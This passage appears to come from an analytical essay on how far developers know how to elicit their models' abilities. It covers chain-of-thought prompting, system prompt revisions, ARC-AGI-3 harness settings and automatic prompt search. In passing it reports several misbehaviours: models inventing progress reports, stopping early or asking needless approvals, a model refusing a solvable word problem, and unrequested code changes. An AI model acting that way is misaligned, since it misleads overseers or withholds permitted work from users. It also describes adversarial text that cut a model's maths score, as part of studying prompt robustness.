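MultiArith contains multi-step arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday knowledge. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the direct-answer prompts also contained eight examples, but without the reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in the table is a later version with extra fine-tuning, so the scores don't show exactly how much hidden ability the 2020 version had.

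A model can't learn arithmetic from five words, so it must already have had most of the ability. Wei and colleagues used Google's LaMDA to test what the written steps contribute. Writing the steps raised its score on GSM8K from 6.5% to 14.3%. When it wrote a row of dots instead, it scored 6.4%, and when it wrote the reasoning after the answer, 6.1%. The gain therefore depended on writing the steps in words before answering.

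Gwern's suggested explanation is that a model like GPT-3 has no working memory apart from the text it has already written, so an immediate answer leaves it nowhere to put intermediate results. It doesn't write them down by default because people rarely show their working in the kind of text it learned from. Small improvements on each step also compound. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises the share of five-step problems it solves from 59% to 95%.

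This explanation came after the discovery, and it doesn't predict which wording will work. Wei and colleagues tried to write worked examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed despite their best attempts, while a third wrote a prompt that got the model to do the task perfectly. On another task, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people either flip it or leave it alone, one researcher's examples led to 99.6% accuracy and another's to 71.4%.

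*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automated search to look for a better prompt than "Let's think step by step". On MultiArith, GPT-3 scored 57.5% with "Let's think", 78.7% with the full phrase, and 82.0% with the best phrase from the search. That phrase was a longer sentence that also called for working step by step, but added "to be sure we have the right answer". The wording is ordinary, and nothing in GPT-3's design singles it out.

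Some gains from this period were smaller than they looked. Kojima and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting raised the score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when they extracted the answers with the plain phrase "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the steps and 52.3% with them. The apparent gain came from a baseline that had failed to extract usable answers. On MultiArith, the change of phrase made little difference, and step-by-step prompting still raised the score from 22.7% to 79.3%.

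### Measuring gains in training compute

A gain of ten points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into training compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Their compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is:

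**CEG = C′ / C**

Here C is the training compute of the model used with the technique, and C′ is the training compute a model would need to reach the same score without it.

On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 29.9% with step-by-step examples in its prompt, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% without them. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model used about nine times as much training compute. Adding the examples therefore helped the smaller model more than increasing its training compute about ninefold would have, so their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was at least 9.

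Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a CEG above 5 on some benchmark, and some were above 20. The figures varied greatly by task:

- Putting solved examples in the prompt gave a CEG of about 2 on two benchmarks and more than 26 on another.
- Step-by-step prompting gave about 9 on several benchmarks, less on others, and more than 67 on joining the last letters of words.
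- Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, ranged from 1 (no gain) on translation to more than 20 on mathematics and factual questions.

A high CEG can also mean that extra training does little for a task. If a model ten times as large scores only slightly higher, even a modest improvement from prompting counts as a tenfold increase in compute. The techniques also use compute themselves. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, but step-by-step answers can take ten times as much compute as direct ones. Generating 100 solutions and having a second model choose among them takes about 200 times as much per question.

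Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers mostly from the papers that introduced the techniques. Researchers seldom publish techniques that failed. Only two of the techniques in their summary are prompting methods, and the gains from step-by-step prompting were smaller on more recent models. OpenAI developed two of the others, WebGPT and InstructGPT, so a gain made after the main training is not necessarily one the developer overlooked. The AI Security Institute gives a similar range, with improvements comparable to using 5 to 20 times the training compute, but it cites existing research rather than a new measurement.

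### New techniques and new uses

Step-by-step prompting was a new technique for arithmetic, which people had already asked GPT-3 to do without success. Other surprises come from tasks that nobody had thought to try, even though a plain request may work well for them.

Working out where photographs were taken, as OpenAI's o3 did in April 2025, seems to be one of the new uses. Goedecke, who cites the case, says that almost all of his own big gains from AI came from finding suitable tasks. He had written many one-off scripts before he realised that a strong model could write almost any of them at the first attempt. He sees some value in the "magic prompts" he mocks, because people can learn from them what they could use a model for.

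He gives no prompts or scores for o3, so we can't tell from his post whether prompting technique played a part. A simple test would be to give the model the same photographs, once with only the question "Where was this taken?" and once with detailed instructions. If the question alone did as well, people had overlooked only that the model could be used for this task.

The historical ciphers that users began solving in September 2026 are a better-documented case. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Church said he needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that he supplied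 a single blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, and that the model transcribed the symbols and broke the code. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September.

Little in this account points to a new prompting technique. Church says that AI mostly adds persistence, and that many such ciphers go unsolved because historians have more important problems. If so, an earlier model might have deciphered the letter if someone had asked it to.

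But the timing fits a different explanation at least as well. AFP attributes the dozens of new solutions to the public release of the latest general-purpose models, and people have solved ciphers with Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. If those models can do something that their predecessors couldn't, users found the ability soon after it appeared. Running older models on the same scans, with the same tools and the same six hours, would help decide between the explanations, but neither article reports such a test. The list also favours puzzles that had already defeated people, so it isn't simply a collection of neglected documents.

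### From past discoveries to undiscovered ones

The GPT-3 paper appeared 19 months before the one by Wei and colleagues, and in that time people greatly underestimated what a public model could do. In the online note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak takes this and similar cases to suggest that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before its release. Matuschak reasons that because people found large gains in earlier models only after release, current models probably have some that nobody has found yet.

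The delay was really shorter than 19 months, because users were already sharing the technique within weeks of GPT-3's release. In one respect this makes the case more awkward for OpenAI, since amateurs using a text-adventure game quickly got past a limitation reported in its own paper. It also suggests that once a model is public, users soon find the gains that anyone could stumble upon.

The probability of another such discovery is hard to estimate, because people remember the searches that succeeded and nobody has counted those that found nothing. Step-by-step prompting gave models somewhere to put intermediate results, which they had lacked, and another gain of that size would probably require removing an equally serious obstacle. By 2023, according to Gwern, developers were routinely training models on step-by-step reasoning, which built the technique into the models.

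The easy discoveries may therefore be used up, and there is some evidence that gains from prompting technique have shrunk. There was already a hint of this in the early experiments, where "Let's think step by step" added 61 points on MultiArith and the automated search for a better phrase added only 3.3 more. That search brought the score to 82%, but it had only looked for a better sentence. In the experiments by Kojima and colleagues, the same model scored 93.0% with a different kind of prompt, which included eight worked examples.

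Finding all the easy improvements for one model also doesn't mean there are none left to find in the next. Step-by-step examples lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's score on GSM8K and tripled the 175-billion-parameter version's. Someone who had tested the technique thoroughly on the smaller model would have had good reason to discard it. A technique that failed on earlier models could work on any new one, and developers can't rule that out without testing it again.

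## What developers' own prompts and guides show about their knowledge

Developers write the system prompts for their own products and publish guides for customers on prompting each new model. They revise both often, and the new advice sometimes contradicts the old. The third premise in the case against developers is that these revisions show how little they know about getting good results.

### The shortened system prompt in Claude Code

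Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), by Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 and measured no loss on its coding evaluations.

Many of the deleted instructions were precautions. When Claude Code was new, Anthropic wanted to rule out the worst outcomes, such as deleted files, and wrote strong rules that it knew would sometimes be wrong. One rule told the model to write no comments (notes in the code for human readers) by default, and never more than one short line. That is bad advice for very complicated code, or for a user who likes comments, but older models wrote so many incorrect comments that Anthropic accepted this drawback. The new prompt tells the model to match the comments, naming and style of the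 surrounding code.

The old instructions also conflicted with each other. In records of its staff's sessions, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason through the conflict first.

Anthropic also removed examples. Its main rule for tools used to be to show the model examples of their use, but it now finds that examples limit the range of approaches its newest models take. In an interview published as Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Shihipar says that removing them was extremely helpful, because the model was more creative than the examples. A tool's design can also suggest how to use it. For instance, Claude Code's to-do list allows a task to be "pending", "in_progress" or "completed". Neither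 Anthropic's account nor the interview gives scores with and without the examples, so it is hard to say how much they held the model back.

Anthropic moved some of the missing text instead of deleting it. Its detailed instructions for reviewing and verifying code are now in "skills", files that the model opens when needed. Instructions for tools used to appear in both the system prompt and the tool descriptions, and now appear only in the descriptions. The 80% figure therefore overstates how much of the text was unnecessary.

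Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports an outside measurement, based on captured copies of the prompts that Claude Code sends. The prompt for Opus had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (a 69% cut) and 514 with it off (81%). The memory instructions may therefore explain why Product Compass reports a cut of about 70% and Anthropic reports one of over 80%. Two cheaper models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, still received a full prompt of 2,094 words with the old rules in it. Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, confirmed to Willison that only the most advanced models get the short version.

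### Idle text and missed gains

Suppose Claude Code completes 70% of a set of test tasks with the long prompt and 70% with the short one, which omits four-fifths of the text. Either the deleted text had no effect for that model on those tasks, or its good and bad effects cancelled out. The result can't show whether another prompt would reach 75% or 90%, though it suggests that the wording has little effect on that test.

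A finding of "no measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the test could detect. If each prompt succeeds on about 80% of 500 tasks, chance alone can put two separate runs up to five points apart, so a real loss of two or three points could go unnoticed.

A result from OpenAI is better evidence that developers had been missing something. In its guide to GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests, while cutting tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. If the 10–15% is a relative increase, a score of 60% would become 66–69%. The longer prompts were therefore lowering scores, and anyone still using them was missing a moderate gain. But OpenAI had found this gain by the time it wrote the guide, so the result is little help in estimating how many others remain.

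The Claude Code episode shows that developers' knowledge can lag behind their models. Shihipar told Willison he had been surprised to hear that examples no longer helped. If Opus 4.8 once ran on the long prompt, as Product Compass's before-and-after figures suggest, then for some time Anthropic gave that model instructions it didn't need. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a change to the system prompt improves the results, Wu said it could not. The team mainly tests whether the model completes well-defined coding tasks, and it is adding tests for behaviour that users complain about, but the tests don't cover everything.

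### Rules about conduct

Many of those complaints are about behavior rather than ability. According to Wu, people dislike it when Claude Code tells them to go to sleep, or when it finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue. Much of a system prompt consists of decisions about how a product should behave, so changes to it are a poor measure of what the developer knows about the model's capabilities.

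This is even more obvious in a chat product. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares unofficial copies of the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The newer prompt forbids the model to tell anyone that self-harm works, discourages the words "genuinely" and "honestly", and specifies which financial details count as sensitive. It also drops a passage against encouraging users to rely too much on Claude. A developer who knew exactly how to get the highest test scores from a model could still make all of these changes.

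Developers also restore some instructions they had deleted. Breunig traced the guidance across four versions of Claude Opus and found that later training makes many instructions unnecessary, but that the old behavior sometimes returns, such as the overuse of "honestly", "straightforward" and "actually".

Rules about conduct can still affect quality. Fable 5's prompt discouraged bullet points without giving a reason, and Breunig thinks this is partly why the model crammed short, curt points into dense paragraphs, though he didn't test the model without the rule. Wu gives a similar example from Claude Code, whose prompt used to tell the model always to verify changes to a user interface. She estimates that such instructions were right about 90% of the time, but verification could waste time when a user only wanted a few words on a page replaced. The team limited the instruction to "larger changes",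 but Wu thinks this version probably isn't good either, because it is unclear what counts as large.

### The guide to Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the guide to the model that the company released in November 2026, is arranged by symptom, like a troubleshooting manual. If the model stops before the work is done, asks for approvals it doesn't need or hands too much work to subagents (further copies of a model that work on parts of a task), the reader can look up which lines to add to the prompt or remove from it. The guide also describes five levels of reasoning effort:

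| Effort | Recommended use | Anthropic's observations |
|---|---|---|
| low | Quick exchanges, well-specified tasks | Scores close to those of Fable 5.1 at higher effort |
| medium | Interactive coding, chat, everyday work | More likely than higher levels to stop early, as is low |
| high (default) | Hard coding, research, long unattended runs | Higher scores than medium on most evaluations |
| xhigh | The hardest long-running work | Slightly higher scores on coding, many more tokens |
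| max | Measuring the model's ceiling, open-ended science and mathematics | Slow, with many more tokens than xhigh |

These observations are useful for getting the best performance for the money, although Anthropic doesn't publish the scores behind them. It also warns that they may not carry over between models, because the amount of thinking behind a level can differ. It therefore advises customers to compare the levels again instead of keeping a setting they chose for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and to review the prompts, skills and harnesses they wrote for those models. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, says that skills written for older models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse.

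At high effort and above, Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. Anthropic tried telling the model to answer directly without deliberating, but this didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort and above. Lowering the effort level does reduce the thinking, but it barely changes the length of the reply. This isn't clear from the setting's name, and customers have to control length through the prompt instead.

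Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* applies to all of the company's current models and links to nine guides for particular models or pairs of models. Anthropic tells readers to treat any technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* takes much the same approach. Its suggested prompts address behaviour OpenAI observed in GPT-6 Astra, and it tells customers to evaluate those prompts on the model and tasks they plan to use. Both companies recommend checking old files for conflicting instructions. Both have also moved towards shorter prompts, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* had already recommended describing the desired outcome and letting the model choose the method.

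On details, their advice differs:

- OpenAI tells customers who switch to GPT-6 to keep their current reasoning effort where the new model supports it, while Anthropic wants them to test the levels again.
- Fable 5.2 may use too many subagents, whereas GPT-6 Astra may use too few.
- Shihipar's team now tries to write fewer prohibitions. OpenAI offers a long list of words and phrases to forbid if customers want less jargon.

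Both companies may be right about their own models, but someone who has learned to prompt one company's models well could have picked up habits that don't suit the other's.

### A recommendation that reversed

Anthropic's advice about models doing more than the user asked for has changed direction more than once. Its *Claude 4 best practices*, which covers models from 2025, warned customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models that they might now have to ask for it. With Fable 5, in June 2026, the problem was too much initiative, and Anthropic supplied a paragraph telling the model not to add features, tidy up surrounding code or prepare for hypothetical needs. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* still lists unrequested fixes among the problems customers may see.

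Fable 5.2 sometimes has the opposite fault and reports nearby problems in the code without fixing them. Anthropic recommends telling the model who owns the code. A customer who kept the paragraph from the Fable 5 guide might now be further restricting a model that already does too little.

Similarly, some earlier models gave so many progress reports that customers told them to save their findings for the end. Fable 5.1 gives few, and Anthropic advises deleting those instructions before adding new ones.

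The models changed, so these reversals don't mean that the earlier advice was mistaken. Asking for extra work may have been right for Claude 4. A developer that kept correcting its advice about the same model would look much less well informed.

### Predicting what works and finding out by test

Shihipar told Willison that models are "more of a biology than a physics", and developers do seem to rely mostly on experiments to learn how well prompts work. These experiments cover only the prompts and tasks that developers have tried. Developers also make some predictions about prompts they haven't run. Anthropic told customers that prompts written for Fable 5 should work well on Fable 5.1 without changes, though it had never seen many of those prompts.

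Developers have learned things from testing that an ordinary user would struggle to find out. Anthropic found that Fable 5 almost stopped inventing progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke false ones, when the prompt told it to check each claim against the result of an action it had taken. Anthropic also found that a fresh copy of the model tends to check work better than a model criticising its own. Finding these things out takes many long sessions and a way of scoring them. Anthropic gives no figures for either result. A company that sells a model also has little reason to publish advice that makes the model look hard to use, although Anthropic did publish the instruction that failed to stop Fable 5.2 from thinking.

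Some of this knowledge comes from customers. OpenAI based its *GPT-5 prompting guide* on its experience training and using the model, and included lessons that the company behind the code editor Cursor learned from tuning its own prompts.

Developers also have little time to test each model. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores kept by a nonprofit that makes AI tests, dates Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026. Each of the first two had a successor within twelve weeks. Even with automatic prompt search, a company can try only a limited number of ideas in that time, and must then check whether the results hold for the next model.

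Nothing in the guides refutes the middle version of the claim, that developers cannot put an upper limit on the remaining gain. The guides give much less support to the strong version, that large gains are already available but undiscovered, because they mostly record gains and failures that developers have already found.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In one case, a developer's knowledge of its own models made a large difference to a benchmark score. ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. Models are scored on how efficiently they play compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

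The adaptation changes what information the model retains. In its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every company, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets long, replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

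OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the company's researchers were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. They read through some of its attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Enabling the two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

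The next model, GPT-6 Astra, benefited even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores in both set-ups:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Medium effort with the adapted harness scored almost 36 points higher than maximum effort with the standard harness. The adapted runs were also cheaper, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for maximum effort. The small differences among the adapted harness's scores are probably noise, because ARC Prize scores a single run instead of averaging several.

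GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness, and no set-up can beat that score, so the elicitation gap can be calculated exactly. The gap was 29.7 points for a tester who used the standard harness but had the resources to use the adapted one. The two settings are the same for every game and contain no hints about the rules, so the gain came from the model's own ability to learn. Like step-by-step prompting in 2020, they let the model use its own earlier work.

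But in this case OpenAI already knew the technique. It trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, and uses both in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. It did not foresee how badly the model would do in a test without them, and it admits that similar low scores had surprised it before. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any customer can use the same settings.

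ARC Prize left companies' special settings out of its standard test because a common set-up keeps the comparison between models fair, it told The Decoder in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard score is better for ranking models under equal conditions, while the adapted score is closer to what OpenAI's customers can get.

Nvidia may have found a gain of this kind in one of Anthropic's models. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to completing every level. The improvement looks large, but TNW doesn't describe the harness, which may have included advice specific to these games. Completing every level is also easier than scoring 100%, because the score depends on efficiency too.

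OpenAI has had success with puzzle games, but its models still aren't easy to use for ordinary work. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but very bad at working out what the user wants, and reports that most user reactions have been negative. He quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceding that the company has more to do to make its models nice to work with and that good results may take "a little extra work".

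## Whether training has made prompting technique matter less

The main objection to the claim that developers don't know how to get the best from their models is that training now provides most of the benefit that clever prompts used to. In 2020, users had to discover for themselves that GPT-3 could do arithmetic if it worked step by step. Developers have since trained models to work this way without being asked. If they have also trained models to use the other helpful techniques, the best possible prompt may now work little better than a plain request.

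### How a prompting trick becomes trained behaviour

Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, the models tried different approaches to each problem and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

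Suppose a model writes out its working in 10% of its attempts. It gets 60% of those right, but only 20% of the attempts in which it answers immediately. Out of 1,000 attempts, 60 are correct with working and 180 are correct without it, so working appears in a quarter of the correct attempts. If training rewards correct attempts and the model learns to imitate them, the share with working rises to 25% after one round, then to 50%, 75% and 90% over the next three. Real training moves in smaller steps, but it also doesn't require anyone to tell the model to write out its working, or even to know that working helps.

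Reinforcement learning can therefore find techniques that no prompt writer has thought of. But it can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally, and only if that behavior helps on the training tasks.

### Bringing out abilities and adding new ones

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, it does the same job as a good prompt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether it does by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the originals with one attempt, but the originals overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters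 solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read an original model's working on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

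Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues intervened inside the models instead in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They looked for internal signals that make an original model perform a particular kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and used its trained counterpart to decide when to apply each one. This closed about 76% of the performance gap between the two for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has.

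Training sometimes gives a model an ability that a prompt could have done little to bring out. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem in one family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, but solved them all after reinforcement learning in stages.

The experiments by Yue and colleagues also count against the objection. Their trained models scored far lower in a single attempt than the original models could in 256 attempts, so training had left much of the ability unused. It had also made some solvable problems harder to solve. A prompt may not be able to recover the difference, since someone with 256 attempts still has to recognise the right answer. These models are also much smaller than today's best commercial ones.

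### Has the gap shrunk since GPT-4?

In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, Willison (2023) warned that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". One commenter on the LessWrong post about an AI overhang thinks the gap between what models can do and what people get them to do has since stayed level or shrunk. The commenter expects large-scale reinforcement learning to bring out most of what a model can do on the kinds of task it trains on, for the same amount of computation per answer. Any large gap that remains should then be on messier work, where success is hard to check.

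The commenter proposes using performance on the trained tasks as an upper bound for performance on the messy ones. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of programming tasks that take a skilled person a day, but at 30% of equally long tasks in running a shop. The bound would allow for up to 50 percentage points of hidden performance at shopkeeping.

Another commenter offers some evidence that clever set-ups add little to programming ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked hard on its own harness but gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their training. On a test of fixing software bugs, Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with only a command line and 74% with a fuller set-up.

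The bound assumes that we can tell which tasks are equally hard for a model, which is difficult. In the same discussion, one commenter blamed poor elicitation for the blunders of AI agents in two tests of open-ended work, because similar errors were much rarer in Claude Code. Others replied that operating a computer through its screen may be harder for models than programming. If so, the bound overstates the hidden ability, but it could be too low if a messy task is easier for the model than the programming tasks.

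The bound is also too low when a model has an unusual ability that its developers never trained or tested. The commenter accepts that niche superhuman abilities could be an exception, and that using far more computation on each answer might improve results as much as 6–12 months of progress. Redwood Research adds that models might do best with strategies unlike any a person would demonstrate, and says that how well elicitation works is an empirical question.

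Still, the bound would have been a useful warning about GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 than in mathematics because the harness discarded its reasoning. A large difference between trained and untrained tasks is a good reason to check the set-up, but a small one is much weaker evidence that there is nothing left to find.

Gabriel Alfour, who wrote the original post, replied that an hour spent learning and trying out prompting techniques still brings "massive returns". He gave no measurements, and even if he is right, people may spend that hour learning only methods that specialists already know.

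### What remains of "Let's think step by step"

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared prompts on GSM8K using three small models from 2024. Mathstral is specialised for mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without special training for reasoning.

| Model | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with human-written solutions as examples |
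|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral, 7 billion parameters | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The phrase raised Llama's score by 14 points and the other two models' scores by about 2. Worked examples, which had tripled GPT-3's score on the same test, lowered Mathstral's by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract a model by making it copy an unfamiliar style. Mathstral's score fell little or not at all when the examples were its own solutions, which supports this explanation.

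Some of the harm that examples appear to cause in such tests comes from how answers are scored. With one example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% under a rule that looked for answers in the example's format, but 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final answer.

Written reasoning may still help a model even when the phrase adds little. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that researchers usually compare the phrase with a prompt for the answer alone, but many models write out their reasoning anyway. They added a condition in which they began the answer for the model and stopped its output after 16 tokens, leaving no room for written reasoning.

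The most accurate of their 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition problems from MATH-500, it scored 2.7 points higher with "Let's think step by step" than when asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points higher than when the researchers cut its answers short. Written reasoning therefore still added 16 points, but the model did most of it without the phrase. When told not to show any working "under any circumstances", 29 open models still wrote long answers about a third of the time, though not all long answers contain reasoning.

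A prompt can also switch off this trained behaviour. When Ariel and colleagues put five example questions, answered without reasoning, before the real GSM8K question, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.67 points on average. When they cut replies short both with and without the examples, so that the models couldn't reason in writing, the examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. Once a model reasons by default, a prompt can do less to improve its answers and can do more harm, because it may stop that reasoning.

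### Rules and politeness

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) describes a "prompting inversion", in which a prompt that helps one model makes its successor perform worse. Khan gave three OpenAI models GSM8K problems in three ways: with no instructions, with a request to think step by step, and with a set of strict rules. Under the rules, the model was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" that had to show every calculation and could not use outside common sense.

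| Model | Problems | No instructions | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

By Khan's account, the rules kept GPT-4o from adding its own assumptions. Without them, it had allowed for absent guests twice in a problem about party bags "per invited guest". GPT-5 rarely made such mistakes, but the rules made it too literal. It refused to work out a lemonade seller's takings because "the same price" might mean the same total price.

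The evidence for a reversal is weak. Khan ran each problem once, and the rules' advantage on GPT-4o was four problems out of 100. Even if the prompts' results differed on only those four problems, chance would produce a result that one-sided one time in eight. The larger GPT-5 test is good evidence that the rules did worse than the step-by-step request, with 79 errors against 48, but they did no worse than no instructions. Khan's label for the GPT-5 version is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model he tested. One of the rules also banned common sense, which is unusually bad advice for word problems, so the result is weak evidence about detailed prompts in general.

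The step-by-step request itself still added 2.36 points on GPT-5. Part of this gain may be due to scoring, because only the prompts with instructions asked for a clearly stated final answer, and Khan's program took the last number in a reply when it found no marked answer.

*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first of the Wharton School's Prompting Science Reports, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The researchers asked each question 100 times with each prompt. They compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". The choice changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, but it raised accuracy on some and lowered it on others, so it made little difference overall. Removing the instructions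 on how to format the answer did lower scores.

Differences of 60 points over 100 runs are far too large to be luck. But they are of little use to someone writing a prompt, who would have to know in advance which questions the models answer better with "please". The researchers ran the models at a setting that nearly always picks the most probable next token, so a slight shift in the probabilities can change almost all 100 answers.

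### Automatic prompt search

People try only a few prompts, so their failure to find a better one may mean little. A program can search much further. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that has a language model improve prompts by reading about their failures:

1. The program starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few training tasks.
2. It collects the model's replies, their scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements.
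3. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. The program tests the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the score improves, it adds the prompt to a pool and scores it on a separate set of tasks.
5. It picks a prompt from the pool to improve next, and repeats the process until the budget runs out. The prompt with the best average score wins.

In step 5, the program chooses among prompts that score best on at least one task, even if their average is lower. A program that always improves the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck. In a comparison on four tasks, that approach gained 6.1 points, while GEPA gained 12.4.

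The main experiments measured scores on new questions:

| Test | GPT-4.1 Mini, start | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA | Qwen3 8B, start | Qwen3 8B, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 38.0% | 69.0% | 42.3% | 62.3% |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 46.3% | 51.7% | 35.3% | 52.3% |
| PUPA (getting help without revealing private data) | 78.6% | 94.5% | 80.8% | 91.9% |
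| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.8% | 52.7% | 36.9% | 38.6% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3% | 59.3% | 27.3% | 32.0% |

Most of the 31-point gain on HotpotQA probably came from context that any careful colleague would have supplied. One of the starting prompts hardly described the job, telling the model only to produce a "query" from a "question" and a "summary". The final version explains that this is the second of two searches, that the query should look for documents the first search missed, and that repeating the original question won't help. The added context may also be why the prompts carried over well between models. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six tests by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

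Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse to find harmless-looking text that would lower a score. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its replies by copying the answer placeholder instead of filling it in, so the trivia disrupted its formatting but may not have affected its mathematics.

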